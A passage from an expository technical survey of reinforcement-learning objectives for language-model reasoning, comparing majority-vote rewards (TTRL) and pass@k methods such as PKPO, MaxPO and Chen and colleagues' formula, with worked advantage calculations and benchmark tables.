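Majority voting can also replace the verifier during training. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every response that matched it. They called this test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test problems, without the answers. Tang and colleagues had rewarded votes for being correct, whereas TTRL rewards agreement with the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

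Training on majority votes raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training, a single answer was also more accurate than the majority vote over 64 answers had been before, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

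However, a wrong majority reinforces itself. Suppose that 5 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 2 give the correct one and the other 9 all differ. Under GRPO, the five get an advantage of +1.48 and the other 11, including the two correct ones, get −0.67. The wrong answer is then likely to get more votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

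He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. In their idealised update, the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer grows by the same factor, so different paths to that answer keep their relative shares. The gradient steps in the two-path example instead favour the path that is already more common.

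Zuo and colleagues attribute their success partly to what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0. This explains less than it seems to, because on any problem where the majority answer is wrong, every positive reward still goes to a wrong answer.

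*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. All problems share the same parameters, and in a typical batch a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The other problems supply the rest, so wrong majorities do serious harm only if their errors push in a common direction. In tests on five models, majority answers and true answers gave updates with the same expected direction, within the margin of error. Flipping 20% of the true marks at random also left the direction unchanged. But flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the true one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

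They also trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems, once rewarding the majority answer and once rewarding the true answer. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which they had deliberately trained on, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority training, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This is transfer between problems, which Yu's one-prompt argument doesn't cover. The model may already have been giving the correct answers in a minority of its samples, so the result doesn't show that it discovered them. Rewarding true answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-vote majority on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% when majority answers were rewarded.

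Training for longer on majority answers to many problems eventually lowers accuracy. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first matched that from training on true answers and then fell, while agreement among the model's answers kept rising. Even their most stable settings collapsed after around 1,000 steps. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more did not. One run on 32 problems improved the model's scores on other tests even though nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the effect of size to two competing processes. With more problems, the model settles on an answer to each one more slowly, but a drift common to all of them grows at the same rate regardless of their number.

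Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, measured how majority rewards affect the chance of finding a correct answer in 16 tries. These are the average percentages for Qwen3-4B on six benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| Majority answers | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| True answers | 45.6 | 70.2 |

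Rewarding answers that matched the majority barely improved single-answer accuracy and lowered pass@16 by 12 points. Switching to a pass@k reward that still treated the majority answer as correct recovered only part of that loss. Pass@k training gives the most weight to problems where few samples earn the reward, and the majority is most often wrong on those problems.

Li and colleagues therefore treat problems differently according to how far the samples agree. When agreement is low, they have the model check the leading answers itself, and they skip the problem if none passes. When agreement is high, they accept the majority answer and add a small bonus for responses of unusual length, to keep the model from settling into one template. These responses may still follow the same reasoning path, so the higher pass@16 doesn't show that the model kept or found more ways of solving each problem.

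## Google DeepMind's estimator and the case for rewarding sets of answers

In May 2025, Walder and Karkhanis of Google DeepMind introduced Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO). Unlike Tang and colleagues' method, it can target any k up to the number of samples drawn. Models trained this way solved more problems within 16 tries than models trained on pass@1, and they made progress on a set of hard puzzles where pass@1 training stalled. Walder and Karkhanis think this is because rewarding answers as a set makes the model explore better.

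### How PKPO divides the reward

PKPO looks at every subset of k samples among the n drawn for a prompt. A subset earns 1 if it contains a correct answer, and each of its members is credited with that 1. Dividing a sample's total credit by the number of subsets gives its new reward:

- A correct sample gets k/n.
- A wrong sample gets k/n times the estimated pass@(k−1) of the other n − 1 samples.

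Eight samples (n = 8) have 70 subsets of four (k = 4). If only one sample is correct, it belongs to 35 of those subsets, and all 35 pass, so its reward is 35/70 = 0.5. Each wrong sample also belongs to 35 subsets, but only 15 of those contain the correct sample, so its reward is 15/70 ≈ 0.214.

Failures receive credit because they share the reward of any set that passes. Only the difference between 0.5 and 0.214 helps the model tell good answers from bad ones, and the 0.214 that all eight samples share adds noise. In their language-model experiments, Walder and Karkhanis therefore subtracted from each subset's reward what the subset would have earned without the sample in question. This amounts to averaging Tang and colleagues' leave-one-out advantage over all the subsets. In the example, the success still gets 0.5 and each failure gets 0.

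Using all the subsets makes the estimate steadier, as long as k is well below n. Sixteen samples contain 12,870 subsets of eight but only one of sixteen. A small k also lets correct samples keep getting credit as more of the samples succeed. With n = 16, a correct sample gets credit at k = 16 only if it is the sole success, while at k = 8 it gets some credit as long as no more than nine of the sixteen are correct.

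PKPO's expected gradient is still the gradient of pass@k, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues confirmed by rewriting the estimator in their own notation. Yu's argument therefore also applies to PKPO when there is a single prompt and each answer is marked 0 or 1. If PKPO favours variety, the reason must be something outside that case.

One solution is to use partial scores. For rewards that can take any value, Walder and Karkhanis train on max@k, the expected best reward among k samples. Suppose four samples score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of the six possible pairs contain the 1 and the other three have a best score of 0.5, so the estimate of max@2 is 0.75. Raising the expected best score can require a different policy from raising the average score.

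### Why scoring a set can favour variety

The best reason to expect variety, even with marks of 0 or 1, involves more than one prompt. Suppose two geometry problems look alike to the model, but one can be solved only with coordinates and the other only with similar triangles. The model can't tell them apart, so it uses coordinates with the same probability q on both. Its success rate is q on the first problem and 1 − q on the second, and its average pass@1 is 0.5 whatever q is. Its average pass@2 is

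1 − ((1 − q)² + q²)/2,

which is 0.5 if the model always uses the same method and 0.75 if it uses each half the time. At k = 8 the figures are 0.5 and 0.996.

Training gets there through the prompt weights. At q = 0.9, the pass@1 gradients of the two problems are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. Pass@2 gives a weight of 1.8 to the problem that the model usually fails and 0.2 to the other. This only rescales each problem's gradient, as Yu says, but the two gradients no longer cancel out, and their average pushes q down towards 0.5, in favour of the neglected method.

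Earlier work had studied this kind of hedging. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) developed an objective that some of them had proposed in a 2022 preprint. The objective is the expected best reward over several tries when the rewards are uncertain. In their simplest example, a policy chooses between two options. In 75% of cases the second option gives a reward of 1, and in the other 25% the first option does, but the policy has no information about which case applies. With one try, the best policy always picks the second option. With two tries, the best policy picks it 75% of the time, and with five tries, 57% of the time.

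The size of the possible reward matters too. In another of their examples, one option always gives a reward of 2, while the other usually gives nothing but occasionally gives a large reward, averaging 1. Both tries share the same random draw, so choosing the risky option twice is no better than choosing it once. If that option gives 10 one time in ten, the best policy for two tries chooses it with probability 0.31, even though its average reward is half that of the safe option. Walder and Karkhanis found similar behaviour in a one-dimensional toy problem with continuous rewards, where training with a larger k produced a more risk-tolerant policy.

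If the rewards are fixed and known, however, there is no reason to hedge. Nishimori and colleagues show that the best policy then always picks the better option, however many tries it has, and that more tries only slow the approach to that policy. They also note that work on language-model reasoning typically assumes fixed rewards. A verifier gives fixed marks for a given prompt, so the uncertainty has to come from the model's inability to tell which method a prompt needs. This is realistic, especially on new problems, but it limits the argument. A model that learned to distinguish the two geometry problems could solve both every time without hedging. The argument also gives no reason to preserve a second correct path to the same answer. Finally, training can't reinforce the neglected method until it appears in a sample, and at q = 0.999, eight samples contain it less than 1% of the time.

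Hedging among known options can still lead a policy somewhere new if a solution takes many steps. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze with one correct route of up to 1,000 steps and two possible actions at each position. Action 1 is correct at 75% of the positions, and a wrong action ends the attempt within a step or two. The policy has separate scores for each position and a general preference between the two actions. The general preference determines what it does at positions it has never reached.

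Ordinary training raised the general preference for action 1 above 90%, but training on the best of several attempts kept it near 75%. If the next eight unexplored positions need action 1 six times and action 0 twice, a policy that picks action 1 with probability 0.75 gets all eight right 1.1% of the time, about six times as often as one that picks it with probability 0.95. With the low-noise estimator described at the end of this section, training on the best attempt also gave higher average scores than ordinary training, with or without a bonus for randomness, at every batch size tested. But the maze gives a point for each step forward, so it rewards partial progress, unlike a verifier that checks only the final answer.

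### Results on mathematics and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 16 samples per problem. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate sets of MATH problems. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and rewarded the share of unit tests that a program passed. They then tested on HumanEval, the 164 problems written to evaluate Codex. The table gives percentages on the test problems after training with k = 1 and with k = 8.

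| Test | Model | Pass@1, trained at k = 1 | Pass@1, trained at k = 8 | Pass@16, trained at k = 1 | Pass@16, trained at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2 2B | 15.9 | 14.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| MATH | Gemma 2 9B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Code | Gemma 2 2B | 19.8 | 17.9 | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| Code | Gemma 2 9B | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
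| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

In all six comparisons, pass@16 rose by 5 to 11 points and pass@1 fell by 1.5 to 4. The averages come from three runs with standard errors mostly below one point, so the gains in pass@16 are much larger than the noise. Models also tended to do best at the k they had trained for. On code, Gemma 2 9B had its highest pass@2 after training with k = 2, its highest pass@4 after k = 4 and its highest pass@8 after k = 8.

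Since pass@1 and pass@16 rise or fall together on any single problem, pass@1 and pass@8 training must spread success differently across problems. After pass@1 training, Llama solved 51.2% of the MATH problems with one try and only 56.8% with 16, so it nearly always solved about half of them and hardly ever solved most of the rest. After pass@8 training, the gap between one try and 16 was 13 points instead of 5.6, because the model solved more problems at least occasionally. A later section covers why single-answer accuracy falls.

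Yu's argument doesn't cover the code results, even on a single problem, because programs could earn partial scores. This may partly explain why the two Gemma models gained nearly twice as much on code as on mathematics, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for us to tell from this comparison.

More randomness alone doesn't explain the gains. Walder and Karkhanis also trained models on single answers with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more possible outputs, and reported the best of several bonus strengths. On code, Gemma 2 9B trained this way had a pass@1 of 35.9%, practically the same as with pass@8 training, but its pass@16 was 65.3%, compared with 71.9% for pass@8 training. An entropy bonus rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among right ones, whereas PKPO rewards samples only for correct answers in the set.

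A model can keep some of the gain in pass@k without losing single-answer accuracy. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger k they measured. The prompt weights may explain why this order works. With k = 8, the model nearly stops learning from problems it solves half the time, and switching to k = 1 lets it learn to solve them reliably. By the two-path calculation, though, training with k = 8 also slows the model from concentrating its probability on one solution path. The switch removes that effect, so a long final phase could erase the gain in pass@k.

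### The puzzles on which pass@1 training stalled

The largest differences came from an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles are hard for models of this size. Walder and Karkhanis trained on 80% of the puzzles, stopping after 1,000 steps without a newly solved puzzle, and tested on the other 20%. The first column of figures gives the percentage of training puzzles the model solved at least once during training, and the other two give test scores.

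| Model and training | Solved in training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 16 (Tang and colleagues' method) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 1 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entropy bonus | 28.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 16 (Tang and colleagues' method) | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
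| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

Here pass@8 training also raised pass@1, from 2.0% to 26.7% for Gemma and from 3.3% to 29.7% for Llama, on puzzles that neither model had trained on. What the models learned in training therefore carried over to new puzzles, which Yu's one-prompt argument doesn't rule out.

One likely cause is that PKPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. If one sample in 16 is correct, its advantage under k = 8 is about eight times what it is under k = 1. The k = 1 runs subtracted the average reward of the other samples but, unlike GRPO, didn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would have made the update from such a group about four times as large. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that Walder and Karkhanis didn't formulate a GRPO-style version of their estimator, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference would remain in a comparison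 with GRPO, the more common method.

Strong reinforcement of lone successes can't be the whole explanation, because the k = 16 runs rewarded them even more and still did badly. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the poor results to the noisier estimate. With k = 16, a puzzle also stops contributing to an update once two of its samples are correct, so training has little opportunity to make occasional successes reliable.

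Training on some problems can also make others harder to solve. Because of this, *POPE* (2026), a paper on learning from hard problems, used Walder and Karkhanis's gradient to test whether a larger k would keep progress on easy problems from hurting performance on hard ones.

### What the comparisons leave open

Walder and Karkhanis treat the share of problems solved at least once during training as a measure of the model's ability to find novel solutions. On the 12,000 MATH problems in their training set, this share was also higher throughout training when k was larger. But the share would grow even if the model never changed. A model with a 0.005 chance of solving a problem on each try has a 55% chance of solving it at least once if it is sampled 16 times on each of ten visits. To tell whether a solution came from training or just from repeated sampling, one would have to give the untrained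 model the same number of tries.

Walder and Karkhanis's test results compare trained models with one another, at no more than 16 samples per problem. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 5% of samples, which gives it a pass@16 of 56%. If pass@1 training lowers the 5% to 1% and pass@8 training leaves it unchanged, the two trained models will have pass@16 scores of 15% and 56%. The pass@8 model would score 41 points higher even though its training taught it nothing about the problem. Ruling this out requires a comparison with the base model at large k, which they didn't make.

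They didn't sort the correct answers by reasoning path either. A larger k kept the entropy of the model's output higher, but entropy also rises when the model words the same method differently. Their results are good evidence that rewarding sets lets a model solve more problems within 16 attempts, and more ARC puzzles in a single attempt. The results don't establish that the model found solutions that were practically out of its reach before, or that it kept more ways of solving each problem.

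### A less noisy estimator for the same objective

In June 2026, Takashiro and colleagues identified a source of unnecessary noise in PKPO. In the version that Walder and Karkhanis used for language models, a correct sample gets a positive advantage or 0, and a wrong one always gets 0. The average advantage is therefore above zero, and an update makes some samples more likely but never directly makes a wrong one less likely.

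The obvious remedy, subtracting the average advantage of the other samples, introduces bias because each sample also affects the others' advantages. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recalculate the others' advantages as if the sample had not been drawn, and subtract the average of those. The result equals the average score of the k-sample subsets that contain the sample minus the average score of the subsets that don't. They call the method MaxPO.

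In the example with n = 8, k = 4 and one success, a subset scores 1 if it contains the correct sample and 0 otherwise, so the correct sample's difference is 1. For a wrong sample, 15 of the 35 subsets that contain it pass, as do 20 of the 35 that don't, so the difference is −5/35, or −0.143. The eight values add up to zero. PKPO multiplies them by k/n, which gives 0.5 for the correct sample and −0.071 for each wrong one.

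With marks of 0 or 1, this makes Yu's observation true of every group of samples as well as on average. Within a group, all correct samples have the same advantage, all wrong samples have the same advantage, and the advantages sum to zero. Ordinary training that subtracts the average of the other samples has the same properties, so the two sets of advantages can differ only by a factor. With eight samples and k = 2, that factor is (7 − c)/3, where c is the number of correct samples. It is 2 when one sample is correct, 1 when four are and 0 when seven are.

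Takashiro and colleagues tested MaxPO with k = 2 and eight samples per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems, and drew 1,024 answers to each problem in five mathematics tests. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GRPO | 40.7 | 55.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, GRPO with entropy term | 38.4 | 56.3 | 70.9 |
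| Qwen, PKPO | 37.2 | 55.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen, MaxPO | 39.9 | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Llama, GRPO | 22.4 | 42.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama, GRPO with entropy term | 22.1 | 43.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama, PKPO | 20.1 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama, MaxPO | 21.8 | 43.8 | 65.0 |

PKPO did no better than GRPO at 16 attempts and only slightly better at 256, a much weaker result than Walder and Karkhanis had reported against their own baseline. The small k may be partly responsible. When Takashiro and colleagues raised k from 2 to 4 in MaxPO, pass@256 went up and pass@1 went down. Noise in the gradient is another likely reason. By the end of training on Llama, the gradient's estimated variance was 77% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO, and MaxPO scored higher at every number of attempts.

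The gain over GRPO is more relevant to Yu's argument because GRPO and MaxPO assign the same relative credit to right and wrong answers within a group and differ only in how much weight they give each group. On Qwen, that difference raised pass@256 by 5 points and lowered pass@1 by less than 1 point. Plyusov and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the prompt weights.

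## ByteDance's experiments, in which pass@k training raised both measures

The strongest claim that a pass@k reward makes models explore comes from a group at Renmin University of China and ByteDance. In August 2025, Chen, Qin and colleagues (not the Chen who led the Codex paper) reported in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that training with this reward raised pass@k without hurting pass@1, and on some tasks raised both. They conclude that exploration (trying new approaches) and exploitation (repeating ones that work) can strengthen each other. However, their formula mainly makes the model learn less from problems it already solves fairly often, and never rewards a new approach as such.

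### Three versions of the method

All three versions apply GRPO's calculation to sets of k samples. The simplest splits a prompt's n samples into separate sets, rewards each set with the highest score in it, and gives every sample its set's advantage. Suppose eight samples are split into two sets of four, and only one sample is correct. The set containing it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Solely because of this grouping, three failed answers are reinforced as strongly as the correct one, while the other four are pushed down.

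The next version draws sets at random from the same samples, so a sample can belong to several sets, and its advantage is the sum of theirs. With 32 samples, this worked better than separate sets. It also scored about as well as separate sets drawn from 128 samples, with a quarter of the sampling. But choosing sets at random still added noise, and pass@k dropped noticeably around step 400.

The final version removes that luck by averaging over every possible set. Let c be the number of correct samples and f the share of sets that contain none of them:

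f = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The set rewards have a mean of 1 − f and a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). A correct sample belongs only to sets that pass, so its advantage is

√(f / (1 − f)).

A wrong sample's advantage is the average over the sets that contain it, some of which pass. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that this simplifies to −c/(n − c) times the advantage of a correct sample.

If n = 8, k = 4 and one sample is correct, 35 of the 70 sets fail, so f = 0.5 and the correct sample gets an advantage of 1. Each wrong sample belongs to 15 sets that pass and 20 that fail, so its advantage is (15 − 20)/35 = −0.14. If four samples are correct, only one set fails, and the advantages shrink to 0.12 for correct samples and −0.12 for wrong ones.

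| Correct samples out of 8 | Pass@4 training: correct | Pass@4 training: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 |

In each row, the pass@4 advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by a single factor, which falls from 0.38 to 0.12 and then to 0. Learning from a prompt nearly stops when the model solves half the samples, and stops completely when it solves five. With 32 samples and k = 8, a half-solved prompt gets advantages of only ±0.035.

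Like the pass@k prompt weight, this limits concentration, because training fades out while path B of the two-path example still has some probability. But the formula gives no extra credit for following B. Four correct samples get 0.12 each whether they all follow path A or each follows a different path. If a new path first appears on a half-solved prompt, it gets about an eighth of the reinforcement GRPO would give it.

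### What the formula maximises

Chen and colleagues designed the advantages directly, so it isn't obvious what quantity the training raises. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked backwards to find it. They wrote the expected update on one prompt as ∇p times a weight that depends on p, and looked for the function of p whose slope equals that weight. They call this function the surrogate reward. For GRPO, it is the familiar 2·arcsin(√p), with a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). For Chen and colleagues' formula, when n is much larger than k, it is

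(2/k) · arcsin(√(pass@k)).

The training therefore maximises an increasing function of pass@k. These are the prompt weights for k = 4:

| p | GRPO | Plain pass@4 | Chen and colleagues, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

GRPO gives prompts at p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 equal weight, while Chen and colleagues' formula gives those at p = 0.9 about a fifteenth as much weight as those at p = 0.1. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, it reduces the weight on prompts at p = 0.9 less than plain pass@4 training does, which gives them almost no weight.

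Yu's one-prompt argument therefore applies here too, and as with MaxPO, it holds within each group of samples. Takashiro and colleagues show that the formula equals MaxPO's advantages, apart from a constant and the division by the standard deviation, so MaxPO's results are also evidence about this kind of training. MaxPO's pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's, and its pass@256 was higher.

### Mazes

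Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40,000 mazes written as text, with 32 samples per maze. The grids measured from 9×9 to 15×15, and the tests also included smaller and larger ones. During ordinary training, pass@k barely rose, and pass@1 improved early and then stalled. These are the final averages over eight maze sizes, in per cent:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
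| Pass@k, separate sets | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Pass@k, random sets | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| Pass@k, closed form | 47.7 | 65.0 |

After ordinary training, extra attempts barely helped, because the model either solved a maze nearly every time or hardly ever did. All three pass@k versions avoided this. But most of the rise in pass@1 came with the closed form, which rewards sets of answers on the same principle as the other two, with less noise. So rewarding sets was not enough on its own to raise pass@1.

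The closed form also helped on maze sizes absent from training. On 17×17 mazes, pass@1 was 10.5% and pass@k was 29.2%, compared with 5.0% for both after ordinary training. The untrained model could solve hardly any mazes, but Chen and colleagues give no scores for it, so it is unclear how often it succeeded.

Training eventually reached high rewards with k = 4, 8 and 16, but took longer with larger k. Raising the learning rate fourfold made training with k = 8 faster than training with k = 4 at the original rate. Much of the delay therefore came from smaller steps, as expected when larger k makes the advantages smaller.

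Chen and colleagues tested two other explanations for the improvement and found support for neither. Pass@k training gives failed samples a share of the reward when their set succeeds, so they checked whether rewarding failures helps by itself. They marked 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers as correct, and both measures got worse as the share grew. They also tried an entropy bonus at three strengths. The strongest could make the model collapse, and the weaker ones never matched pass@k training.

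### Puzzles, mathematics and a second stage of training

To test whether ordinary training could build on the result, the group trained with the closed form first and then switched to pass@1 training. Each cell below shows pass@1 and then pass@k, in per cent. Enigmata is a collection of 36 kinds of computer-generated puzzle. The mathematics scores are averages over four competition-level tests, and the last row is the average of two tests with images.

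| Model and test | Before | Pass@1 training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 1.1 / 10.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 | 5.0 / 15.4 | 5.5 / 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
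| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, mathematics | 12.6 / 35.1 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Before the second stage, pass@k training beat pass@1 training on pass@k in all seven rows, by 1 to 8.5 points. On pass@1, it was clearly better only with the 7B Qwen model, and the two methods were otherwise within a point of each other. Compared with the untrained model, pass@k training raised both measures in every row but the last.

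The two-stage 7B model scored 30.8% on Enigmata with one answer per puzzle, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 22.7% and GPT-4o at 14.2%. But the 7B model had trained on this kind of puzzle, so the comparison mostly shows how well a small model can do after specialised training.

The 7B model's gains also carried over to other tasks. On KORBench, a set of reasoning tasks with newly invented rules, pass@1 was 36.5% before either kind of training, 37.7% after ordinary training and 47.7% after pass@k training. On the 2025 AIME, it was 5.4% after ordinary training and 7.1% after pass@k training, a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

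For Llama, pass@k training sometimes only made the drop in pass@k smaller. On the easier part of OlymMATH, one of the four mathematics tests, the 3B model's pass@k was 14.4% before training, 4.0% after pass@1 training and 8.8% after pass@k training. Comparing only the two trained models would hide this drop, because pass@k was about twice as high after pass@k training as after pass@1 training.

### Learning less from easy problems

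Chen and colleagues changed GRPO's advantages in other ways to find out which feature of the formula mattered. Setting them to zero on easy problems only made progress stall later. Reducing them gradually as the success rate rose let the training reward keep growing. Shifting the strongest updates towards harder problems ended the model's plateau sooner. Shifting them as far as problems with one success in 32 attempts made pass@k rise quickly at first, but pass@1 lagged behind.

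A mixture did better than pure pass@k training on Enigmata, on both pass@1 and pass@8. It relies on GRPO's advantages for hard prompts and shifts towards the pass@k ones as the share of correct samples, p̂, rises:

p̂ · (pass@k advantage) + (1 − p̂) · (GRPO advantage).

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the pass@k part is close to zero on easier prompts. Unless k is small compared with n, the mixture is therefore almost the same as GRPO multiplied by 1 − p̂, the kind of factor that Plyusov and colleagues used. So a method with hardly any explicit pass@k signal outperformed the pass@k formula it came from, which suggests that the benefit comes from giving easy problems less weight, whatever the method.

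Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the factor 1 − p̂ as regularisation, a restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training problems too closely. The corresponding surrogate reward is

arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)).

The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it discourages the model from becoming certain. The researchers suggest that leaving some probability on wrong answers may preserve approaches that help on other problems, but they haven't proved this.

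Their own trial of the mixture was less impressive and gave no sign of both measures rising together, though the run was short and the model small. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 40 steps with eight samples per problem and k = 4. Averaged over three competition tests, pass@1 was 20.5%, compared with 21.3% for GRPO, and pass@8 was 42.9%, compared with 43.3%. The mixture scored higher than GRPO only from 32 attempts upward, and at 256 attempts it reached 73.3%, compared with 72.5%.

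### Entropy as evidence of exploration

Chen and colleagues support their account with two measurements of variety. On mazes, the share of distinct answers among wrong responses stayed flat during pass@1 training and increased during pass@k training. On puzzles, the entropy of the model's output fell to a low level during pass@1 training, but during pass@k training it stayed higher and began to rise after about 200 steps. Slower learning could explain why entropy fell less, but not why it rose, so something in the training was actively making the model's choices more varied.

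Neither measurement shows that the model found more ways to solve a problem. The first counts only wrong answers. The second averages the model's uncertainty about the next token over all positions, and a model can be uncertain about many things besides its method. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that this average mixes successful responses with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, and that length also affects it. It concludes that higher overall entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better training. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that a model can keep its entropy high by choosing at random among plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring entropy over whole responses doesn't solve this, because wrong responses far outnumber right ones.

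A fall in token entropy can also be mistaken for a loss of variety. In an experiment in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), token entropy collapsed because routine tokens became predictable, while semantic entropy, which measures variety in meaning, stayed high. Semantic entropy also predicted accuracy better. Researchers disagree about whether entropy helps at all, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that several studies found improvements when entropy fell.

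Chen and colleagues ranked problems by the entropy of the model's responses and used GRPO's advantages on the higher-entropy half and pass@k advantages on the rest. This combination beat either kind of training alone on both measures. The result shows that entropy can help choose between objectives, but not that the extra entropy consisted of new solution paths.

### New ability or saved-up variety

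Chen and colleagues think the second stage worked so well because pass@k training had led the model out of a local optimum, a state in which small changes no longer help. A more modest explanation is that pass@k training preserved solutions that pass@1 training would have eliminated, and the second stage then made those solutions reliable.

The mathematics results fit the more modest explanation, that training puts more weight on solutions the model already has. In all four models, the second stage raised pass@1 by 0.3 to 3.3 points and lowered pass@k by 0.7 to 3.7 points, as if the models had become more reliable but less varied. But when the group repeated both stages on the 1.5B model, pass@1 rose again, to 25.7%, and pass@k recovered to 54.7%, its highest value.

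The Enigmata results are harder to explain by saved-up variety alone. If the second stage had only taught the 7B model to always solve the puzzles it could already solve within eight test samples, its pass@1 would have risen to its earlier pass@k, at most 29.8%. It rose slightly higher, to 30.8%. The difference was much larger on cryptography puzzles, where pass@k had been 39.7% and pass@1 rose to 96.9%. The model must therefore have learned to solve over half of the cryptography puzzles after missing them in all eight earlier samples.

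The model may still have been able to solve some of those puzzles, since a model with a 5% chance per sample fails all eight times in about two-thirds of cases. Puzzles of the same kind also share methods, so a technique learned on one could have carried over to the rest. The 32B model got 95.8% on the cryptography puzzles with pass@1 training alone, so the set reward wasn't essential for learning them. The set reward may have started the 7B model's learning, though, since pass@1 training had left that model at 1.2%.

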